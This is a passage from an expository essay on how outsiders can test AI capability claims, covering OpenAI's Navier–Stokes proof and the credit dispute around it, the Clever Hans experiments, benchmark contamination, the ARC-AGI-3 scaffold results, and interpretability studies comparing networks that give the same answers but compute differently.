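| Summarise the chain of thought for each result | Ten summaries | None, but totals for messages and tokens |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Computing estimates, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens, but no price |
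| Provide a formal proof or state its status | Lean code for many of the proofs, with more promised | Complete Lean proof |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many attempts failed | Number of problems attempted | Reasons for the effort, and a general description of the other problems |
| Fund work to help people understand the results | Workshops, conferences and special programmes | Not mentioned |

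OpenAI followed some of this advice closely, especially by reporting the number of attempts, which it had left out in the summer. It was least thorough in providing the details the group wanted for each result. An average of three hours could mean that nearly every problem took about three hours, or that most took minutes and a few took days. Ten summaries cover less than 3% of the 372 results and are weak evidence about the rest unless OpenAI picked them at random.

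The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI did not agree, replying that such tests help it develop tools for science and that it was working towards releasing the model.

### People and sources behind the Navier–Stokes proof

A reader of the Lean proof alone would have no idea how much OpenAI's staff had contributed. OpenAI describes their part in some detail:

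1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, staff started groups of agents on all those still open and on several other problems. They gave statements A to D of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem, about fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the solution to the simpler problem.
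3. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when one became available.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

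None of these steps required a person to supply the mathematical idea, and OpenAI doesn't suggest in its account that anyone did. But people chose the target, decided which partial results to share and provided a lot of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters. The proof is therefore evidence of what thousands of agents can do with guidance and a very large budget. The October release is better evidence of what one agent can do with one prompt.

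The proof also drew on earlier research. Howlett reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to build an outside force that makes a flow break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used that approach and AI to solve the frictionless problem with an outside force. They published on 7 September, a day before OpenAI.

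Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions and did not get an answer. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It also pointed out that the proofs differ significantly and that its frictionless result involves no outside force.

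These differences make direct copying less likely, but they can't show whether the drafts influenced the model in a more general way. To settle that, an investigator would need the training data, and probably a comparison with a model trained without the drafts.

### Complaints and replies

Mathematicians had objected to OpenAI's practices before the October release. In August, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) that OpenAI should meet the same academic standards as other researchers. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and already met the standards expected of human mathematicians.

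The day after the October release, a group of professional mathematicians whose Chinese name translates as the Human Mathematics Association called the release a show of power rather than scholarship. The group said mathematicians had never asked for this work and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, shared the statement, according to 金融界. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomed scrutiny, would correct errors quickly and would withdraw papers it couldn't repair. This reply addressed possible mistakes, but the association objected to the release as a whole and would not have been satisfied even if every proof were correct.

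Woit made a narrower demand, that mathematicians who use AI agents should describe how they obtained their results, as experimental scientists have to, so that others can learn the methods and settle questions of credit. One reader objected that a proof a computer can check is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Another asked why we should demand more of a language model than of a person. Woit answered that reproducibility wasn't the point, and that mathematicians need to understand these tools to decide how to deal with them.

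If a company claims only that a theorem is true, a Lean proof is enough. But OpenAI wrote that its goal in releasing the Navier–Stokes result was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models." That is a claim about capability, which a proof alone can't establish. Unlike most mathematicians, OpenAI also has a commercial interest in such a claim, because it sells access to its models.

### A discovery that outsiders cannot check

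A company can have good reasons to withhold the evidence for a result, especially in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details carried little risk.

Suppose instead that a company's unreleased model found a weakness in an algorithm that people rely on. Publishing the method could help attackers, so the company might announce the discovery without naming the algorithm or describing the attack. Secrecy would be reasonable, but most people would have to take the word of those who had seen the evidence.

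If the company showed its work to a government's cybersecurity agency, the agency could confirm the discovery without revealing the details. Such an agency employs specialists and doesn't profit from making AI models look powerful, so its confirmation would be good evidence that the weakness was real. That evidence would be weaker than a proof anyone can check, because readers would have to trust the agency's competence and honesty.

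A second government's confirmation would be a separate check if its specialists worked through the mathematics themselves. If they mainly reviewed the first government's assessment, a mistake in that assessment could mislead both governments. It could be further evidence if the company hurried to replace the algorithm in its own products, because it would have little reason to pay for that change if it doubted the discovery.

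Outsiders can sometimes test a secret attack without learning how it works. They create a new key, keep the secret part to themselves, and ask the company to recover it. But this works only if the attack is fast enough to run. An attack that reduced the work of breaking a cipher from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a major discovery, yet a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry it out. To confirm an attack of this kind, specialists would have to examine the argument itself. (Cryptographers can also construct proofs that reveal nothing beyond their truth.)

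A confirmation would give someone who runs a bank's network good reason to list the algorithms the network uses and prepare to replace them. It would be much less useful to someone judging how good AI models are at breaking codes, who would also need to know how many algorithms the model attacked, how much computing it used, and how much of the work human cryptographers did.

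## Outside tests designed to tell mechanisms apart

Outsiders who make a fresh key and ask a company to recover it choose the input themselves, which the audience at a demonstration can't do. An experimenter with that freedom can often learn a good deal about a system's mechanism from black-box access alone, and the classic example is a study of a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 visitors came to a Berlin courtyard to see Hans, a horse that answered questions by tapping a forefoot. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped nine times and then ten. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse also seemed to read German, tell the time and know which day of the week any date fell on. Deliberate trickery seemed unlikely, because the horse's owner, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, charged no fee, and Hans answered some strangers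 when von Osten was away.

That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for tricks. One man watched von Osten's eyes, another his right hand, and so on. They found no tricks and no unintentional signals of any kind known at the time. The commission left open whether Hans could think, but many people believed it had concluded that he could.

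The commission had tried a few questions whose answers the questioner didn't know, with mixed results. Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, did this systematically. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer.

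| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Von Osten's supporters had always blamed failures on the horse's moods or tiredness. Pfungst alternated the trials, so for tiredness to explain the results, Hans would have had to tire and recover from one question to the next. The supporters also said that Hans lost respect for people who didn't know the answer, which would explain the table equally well. But Hans did just as badly with a questioner who knew the answer when large blinders blocked his view. He was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, and in 6% of 35 when he could not.

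Pfungst then watched the questioners and found the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to see the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, people jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and Hans stopped. To check that people weren't reacting to the horse, two observers with stop-watches timed the movements of the head and the hoof. When Pfungst asked the questions, the head moved first in at least 92% of the trials in each series. The timings for von Osten, whose movements were much smaller, were far less consistent.

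The most convincing evidence came when Pfungst made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and again stayed bent forward too long, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst could also explain why Hans tapped faster for large numbers, which people had taken as a sign of intelligence. Questioners who expected a long count leaned further forward, and Hans tapped faster the further they leaned.

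Hans had sometimes been right when the questioner was wrong, and these cases won him many followers. One questioner, a count, thought the date was 7 September, but Hans correctly tapped eight times. Pfungst found records of only seven such cases. He thought that in most of them the questioner had probably lost concentration and moved one or two taps late, which happened to cancel out the questioner's own mistake.

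Pfungst learned part of the mechanism using only outside tests. He established that the answers came from the questioner and that Hans received them by sight, but not how Hans's eyes and brain detected a movement that a circus manager had missed.

### Choosing inputs that separate two mechanisms

The ordinary exhibitions could not show whether Hans could add, because a horse that adds and a horse that watches its questioner will both succeed when the questioner knows the answer. When the questioner doesn't know the answer, only the horse that adds should succeed. A horse that could get 29 sums in 31 right would fail twice in a row only about once in 240 tries, so two failures in a row under this condition would have been better evidence about whether Hans could add than a thousand successes with questioners who knew the answers.

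The same method works for software. The experimenter states two candidate mechanisms, finds inputs for which they would produce different outputs, and tests the system on those inputs. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures in its training data. A classifier that relies on such a tag may miss a horse when the tag is cropped out, and report a horse when the tag is pasted onto a picture of a car. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would not expose the problem, because they would carry the same tag.

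Williams and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind to people who study networks from the inside. They suggest looking at unusual cases, how performance breaks down, and effects that only a particular algorithm would produce. As Moore's theorems imply, a good result rules out the rival mechanism but leaves open others that nobody has thought of.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

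A language model that answers a published question correctly may have worked out the answer or remembered it from training. GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, has been on the internet since 2021. To separate the two explanations, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers in 50 different ways, keeping the solution steps the same.

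Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on math problems with the names or numbers changed, and most did worse than on the originals. Changing the names made little difference, while changing the numbers made more. In a separate experiment, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and scores fell by up to 65%. They suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training data.

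But Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which nobody had intended. A model that chose all the right steps but sometimes made mistakes in long sums would therefore also do worse on the new versions. When Długosz and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 of the models, allowing for some problems being harder than others, only eight showed a statistically significant change.

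They then gave those eight models other prompts. In two of these, the model wrote a short program and a computer ran it, so the model had to find the steps but not do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the new prompts. One prompt mainly reworded the worked examples before the question, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. A non-significant drop can still be real, especially with only 100 original problems. Długosz and colleagues also did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

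Newer models handle such changes much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Only one model, GPT-4o mini from 2024, collapsed when given irrelevant material, and the stronger models handled most changes of wording and layout. The weakness Mirzadeh and colleagues found was therefore not a permanent limit on language models.

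Other researchers have made larger changes. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the four arithmetic signs new meanings in each problem. If "+" means "add the numbers, then subtract 2", then 7 + 5 is 10, and a model that repeats the published answer from memory will be wrong. *INDUCTION* (2026) describes a small trial that replaced the symbols in 30 logic problems with nonsense words such as "Blorp". Gemini 3 went from 12 correct answers to 10, and GPT-5.2 from 20 to 22, so neither seems to have relied much on the usual symbols.

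Success on an altered problem is good evidence against recall. Failure is more difficult to interpret, because the alteration may have made the problem harder. For example, a person who knows how to add would also make mistakes if the meaning of "+" changed on every page.

### How contamination and private testing raise a score

Contamination can raise a score a lot. If a model remembers a fraction *c* of the answers and can solve a fraction *p* of the other questions, then:

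score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*

A model that has memorized half the answers on a test and can solve 60% of new questions will score 80%. Someone who sees only that score can't distinguish it from a model that has memorized nothing and can solve 80% of new questions, but testing it on twenty or thirty new questions might be enough to make them suspicious.

A company can also raise its score without any contamination by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. Suppose that 27 versions would each get 70% of questions right in the long run, and that each takes a different 100-question test. Chance alone typically moves a score by four or five points, and the best of the 27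 will score about 79% on average. If that version takes another test, its expected score is 70% again.

Organisers can reduce both problems by keeping questions secret and limiting the number of attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on an abstract puzzle competition, gives leading scores only for unpublished puzzles.

### What errors reveal about a model of orbits

New test items cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers to all of them. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton could predict the same positions by calculating forces with his law of gravitation, which he could also use to answer many other questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits had made the same advance, from fitting orbits to using a more general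 law.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict positions almost perfectly in systems it had never seen. They then gave it the force on each planet at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and trained it to predict the force at the remaining points. If it had already been using Newton's law, it should have needed very few examples, but its predictions were poor.

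The errors were more informative than the low accuracy. In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had been using that law inaccurately, the software should have found something close to it each time. Instead, the software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't involve distance at all. As a check, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The software found Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the task was possible.

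Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that had been trained on the board game Othello and suggested legal moves nearly every time. When they trained the networks to reconstruct the board as well, the reconstructions were often wrong, but a wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. We would expect this from a network that had learned only as much about the board as predicting the next move requires.

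These experiments require permission to train the model further, which companies may not give. Vafa and colleagues could only prompt o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of mid-2025. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked for the remaining force values. Most results were poor, but the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models may have known Newton's law and failed to see that it applied.

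The transformer's failure also had a more specific cause than its general design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that its input divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate labels, and that the network never fully learned which labels were neighbours. They trained networks on exact coordinates instead and examined their internal calculations. Networks given the last 100 positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while those given only the last two calculated forces, as Newton did. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the most accurate network would have missed the ones that calculated forces.

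An experimenter could probably tell these two kinds of network apart from outside by simulating a planet that a collision knocks onto a new orbit. A network that calculates forces would need only two positions from after the collision to predict the next one. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would make wrong predictions for longer, because most of those positions would at first come from the old orbit.

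### Performance and competence

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, their knowledge of a language, from their performance, what they actually say when they may be tired, distracted or limited by memory. Philosophers and psychologists apply the same distinction to machines, because a system can fail a reasoning test for causes that have little to do with its ability to reason.

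A dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

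Alex Lawsen replied that the test was at fault. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a full answer for 15 discs lists at least 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, that is more than 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. Lawsen reported that models did well when he asked for a program that would print the moves. Apple had also given the models zero on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

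Lawsen's objections explain only some of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Neither a limit on length nor an impossible puzzle explains that difference. The Apple researchers suggested that the models had seen fewer examples of the river-crossing puzzle in training. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have written it from memory.

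People can use the distinction to excuse any failure, as von Osten did when he said that Hans was in a bad mood. Anyone who blames a failure on performance should therefore say what interfered, remove it and test again. Długosz and colleagues did this when they let a computer do the arithmetic. Raschka mentions that the scaffold may also interfere, since companies develop a model mainly with one scaffold and a test that uses a different one may underestimate the model.

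### A jump from 7.8% to 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, made the size of this effect clear in September 2026. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games. Astra scored 99.9%, up from 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra took the test with two scaffolds. In the standard one, it had to choose which notes to keep as it played. The other used OpenAI's features to save the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

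| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that saves hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so the standard scores greatly understate what Astra can do when it keeps its earlier reasoning. The table also makes the famous jump harder to interpret, because ARC Prize's *Results* does not list the scaffold used for each score. If Sol's 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, and the rest of the jump comes from the software around the model. Someone could settle this by testing Sol with its hidden reasoning saved as well.

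A jump on unfamiliar games does rule out some mechanisms. Astra could hardly have remembered the solutions, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for these scores. (It does have to send them to the companies' servers, so the secrecy isn't perfect.)

The number of actions Astra took is evidence against blind trial and error. A language model's response time reveals little about its method, partly because it depends on how much text the model writes, but an experimenter can count moves in a game exactly. If a level needs a particular sequence of ten moves, with four choices at each turn, a player guessing blindly has about a million sequences to try. At maximum effort, with its reasoning saved, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when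 the models won.

The count covers only moves in the game. Once Astra has worked out the rules, it could still search thousands of possible sequences in its reasoning before making a move. When ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote programs to do this kind of planning, including one called maze_solver.py. ARC Prize also describes the winner of a separate contest for open-source entries, a small model that plays by writing and running Python throughout. Players can therefore use quite different methods in these games.

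The jump is also weak evidence for any explanation that depends on a special feature of Astra, such as recurrent depth. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%. Either those models share the feature, or a model can score this high without it.

Another possibility is that Astra trained on many similar games. That would not be contamination in the usual sense, and the resulting skill would be real, but it might not extend far beyond games of this type. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed goals and are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A useful next test would be a game in which actions sometimes fail at random. A model that is good at working out unfamiliar rules in general should learn to allow for this after a few failures, while one that had learned to expect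 deterministic games would probably keep inventing rules to explain each failure.

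## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

Counting a model's moves in a game doesn't show how the model chose them. Researchers who train their own small networks can read every weight and intermediate value, and several groups have used this access to compare networks that give the same answers. They have studied one arithmetic task more closely than any other.

### Adding numbers on a circle

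Modular addition works like a clock, starting again from zero when it reaches a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so a three-hour meeting that begins at 10 ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add with a modulus of 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 minus 113). There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and they trained the network on 30% of them.

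The network received each number as an arbitrary label, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. By the end of training it had given each number a position on several circles, and it added by rotation. On one of the circles, the sum 100 + 50 works like this:

1. The network places each number *n* at 14*n*/113 of a turn. For 100 that is 1,400/113, or twelve whole turns and 44/113 of another, so 100 sits at 44/113. In the same way, 50 sits at 22/113.
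2. It combines the two positions into a single rotation of 66/113. It stores positions as sines and cosines, so it has to multiply them and combine the products, as in the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and 66/113. The number 37 sits at exactly 66/113, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

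One circle barely separates 37 from 29, which sits next to it at 67/113 and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with multipliers of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. On the second circle, 29 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 29 about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing signals from the network. Removing the five multipliers' signals reduced its performance to chance, while removing the signals for all the other multipliers improved it slightly.

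### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this method the clock and described a second one. They trained two kinds of transformer with a modulus of 59. One was standard, and in the other they fixed the attention, which determines how much each position in the text draws on the others, so that it treated all positions equally. This removed the network's easiest way to multiply. Both networks answered every question correctly and placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks combined the positions on the circles differently.

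Adding 10 and 3 on a clock face shows the difference. The clock method adds their angles, 300° and 90°, to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The second method finds the point halfway between the 10 and the 3. This point is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, at 15°, where the hour hand points at half past twelve. The halfway points for 11 + 2 and 6 + 7, which also make 1, lie on the same line through the centre. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the point is on, which it does by doubling the point's angle, in this case from 15° to 30°. The regions around the lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza.

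The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway points for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are different. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and their halfway points give weak scores. If *w* is the angle between the positions of one number and the next, the two methods score a possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* as follows:

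| Method | Score on one circle |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)\| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) |

The clock method always gives the right answer a score of 1. The pizza method's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers being added are on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the score is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but 0.26 for 10 + 3. The network still gets sums like 10 + 3 right because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

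An observer who saw only the answers could try all 3,481 questions without learning which network was which, but one who also saw the scores would have a good chance of telling them apart. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the score for the right answer varied independently of the difference between the two numbers. The result was 0.85 for the standard network and 0.17 for the one with fixed attention. The researchers also found many networks that used neither method. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles.

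Later work suggests that the clock and the pizza are more alike than their names imply. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded networks released by Zhong and colleagues and grouped the neurons by circle to study them. In both kinds, the first layer's activity formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two positions as the pizza method does. The two designs were also nearly indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

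*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes more abstractly what the networks share. Each circle narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave only one, much as the second circle ruled out 29 in the example above.

The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores still stand despite these findings, and the two kinds of network may process the same disc differently in later steps. Whether they use "the same algorithm" then depends on how abstractly one describes it, as with Marr's cash register. Even a network whose internals researchers have examined can contain a step they haven't explained. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by trying every input,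 as someone who couldn't see inside the network would have done.

### Ten training runs of one language model

Networks trained on a single sum are very simple, so similar measurements of a language model are useful. Pythia-160m is a small language model with 162 million weights. Its developers trained it once and later released nine more runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text.

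He and colleagues compared the attention heads of the ten runs. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head gives weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds up information from them in proportion to those weights. For example, a head could bring a name from the start of a sentence to the last word, where the model predicts what comes next. Pythia-160m has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

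The task was to finish sentences that broke off just before a name. In one, Mary and John had gone to a shop and John was giving someone a drink, so the missing name was Mary. To find the heads that carried the answer, He and colleagues also ran the model on a second version in which Mary gave the drink, so the answer was John. They recorded the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last word of the second version, then ran the first version again with those outputs substituted. They counted the set as sufficient if the model then preferred the second version's answer in more than 90% of 1,000 pairs of sentences.

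| Run | Accuracy on the task | Heads in smallest sufficient set | Success rate of best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.1% | 1 | 99.4% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 1 | 97.8% |
| 9 | 96.0% | 2 | 88.9% |
| 1 | 98.1% | 2 | 86.5% |
| 7 | 98.5% | 2 | 67.3% |
| 6 | 98.9% | 2 | 61.4% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 3 | 75.4% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 3 | 27.7% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 3 | 23.6% |
| Original | 97.0% | 5 | 28.9% |

Accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how many heads a run needs. Runs 8, 1 and 5 have accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, but they need one, two and three heads respectively.

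The exact counts depend partly on the 90% threshold. If it were 85%, runs 1 and 9 would also need only one head. But no threshold would remove the gap between run 2, in which one head is almost always enough, and run 5, in which the best head succeeds less than a quarter of the time. The count of five for the original run is less certain than the others, because He and colleagues showed that no pair of heads was enough but found the set of five by a search that could have missed a set of three or four.

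The heads also changed during training. In the original run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the final step, 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set that the search found changed size twelve times, growing from one head to five. A developer who inspected the model at step 20,000 and then checked only its accuracy would have had no reason to think the inspection was out of date.

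Larger models differ in the same way. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights needed three attention heads to recall a country's capital, while the one with 1.5 billion needed two. All three were right at least 99.9% of the time.

Models from different training runs sometimes need the same number of heads. He and colleagues gave the sentence task to five models that shared the design of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and differed only in their random seeds. Each model needed exactly two heads. The replacement test covers only the last word, so it identifies which heads deliver the answer there but misses most of the earlier computation.

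Two runs could also follow the same steps using different numbers of heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the steps stayed fairly consistent across training and across models of different sizes, even though the components carrying them out changed. The ten runs are therefore strong evidence that equally accurate models can use different components, but weaker evidence that they follow different steps.

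### Two networks that draw the same skull

The differences are much easier to see in networks that draw pictures. Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. It showed a user 15 pictures, the user picked one or more favourites, and the site produced a new generation from them. A small neural network generated each picture by taking in each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel at once, like a page listing all 8,100 of the sealed multiplier's answers.

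One of the pictures that users bred was a skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) built a second network with the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The two skulls look identical.

The activity of each unit inside these networks can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, most of these pictures are symmetrical from the early layers on, and the network has separate units for the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the face match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation fractured, because separate parts do the same job for the left and right sides, and entangled, because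 parts that should be independent affect each other. They also looked for a tidier pattern in combinations of units, but still found disorder.

The bred network's history may explain its tidiness. Its ancestors produced symmetrical shapes, and then something like a face, long before any produced a skull. The copy was trained directly on the finished picture. In an earlier experiment, researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to reproduce a fixed picture, without people choosing along the way, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the use of gradient descent.

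Kumar and colleagues argue that such differences could affect later learning. A network that uses one mechanism for both sides of a face can learn a new jaw once, while a network with two mechanisms has to learn it twice. Similarly, if a language model did arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, a better method learned in one subject wouldn't help in the other.

It is unclear whether large language models have this problem. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They point out that GPT-4 might have one general way of counting or just have learned enough separate ways to cover both cases. They also cite research on how Claude adds, and Mirzadeh and colleagues' disputed results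 on altered school problems.

There is also reason to expect less fracture in large models, because a language model has to handle an enormous range of tasks with a limited number of weights and so gains from reusing its parts, whereas a network that draws one skull does not. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on trillions of skulls might discover symmetry, but they think it might instead accumulate more patches. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that researchers have increasingly found regularities as networks have grown, including common representations across different models. This is evidence against the idea that every large model organises its knowledge in its own way, but it doesn't show that the organisation is tidy, because two models could share the same patchwork.

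### When the differences affect behaviour

New questions can expose a difference if training covered only some of the possible ones. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to divide modulo 97. In fewer than 1,000 steps it got at least 99% of its training questions right, but for tens of thousands of steps it got almost none of the others right. After about 79,000 steps it reached 99% on those too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Testing only on the training questions would have given almost the same score at step 1,000 and step 79,000.

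Even tests on new questions can reveal a change of mechanism only after a delay. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied also memorised its training sums first. When they examined it at different stages of training, they found that the circle method had developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. For a while, the network contained a general method for addition but still failed most sums it hadn't seen. Its score on new sums jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers.

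There are no new inputs left to try on the trained clock and pizza networks, but the two behave differently when damaged. When Zhong and colleagues cut each network back to three circles, the standard network still got every sum right, while the accuracy of the fixed-attention network fell to 91.4%. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network scored 32.8% and failed completely when the two numbers differed by particular amounts, as the pizza formula predicts.

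The two skull networks also respond differently to changes in their weights. When Kumar and colleagues changed single weights in the bred network, the mouth opened wider or an eye winked, while similar changes in the copy distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, which could mislead readers, but they also published the full set.

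The effects of damage are harder to interpret in language models. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove attention heads, later parts of the model can partly compensate. A small drop in performance might therefore mean either that the heads contributed little or that later parts compensated for their removal.

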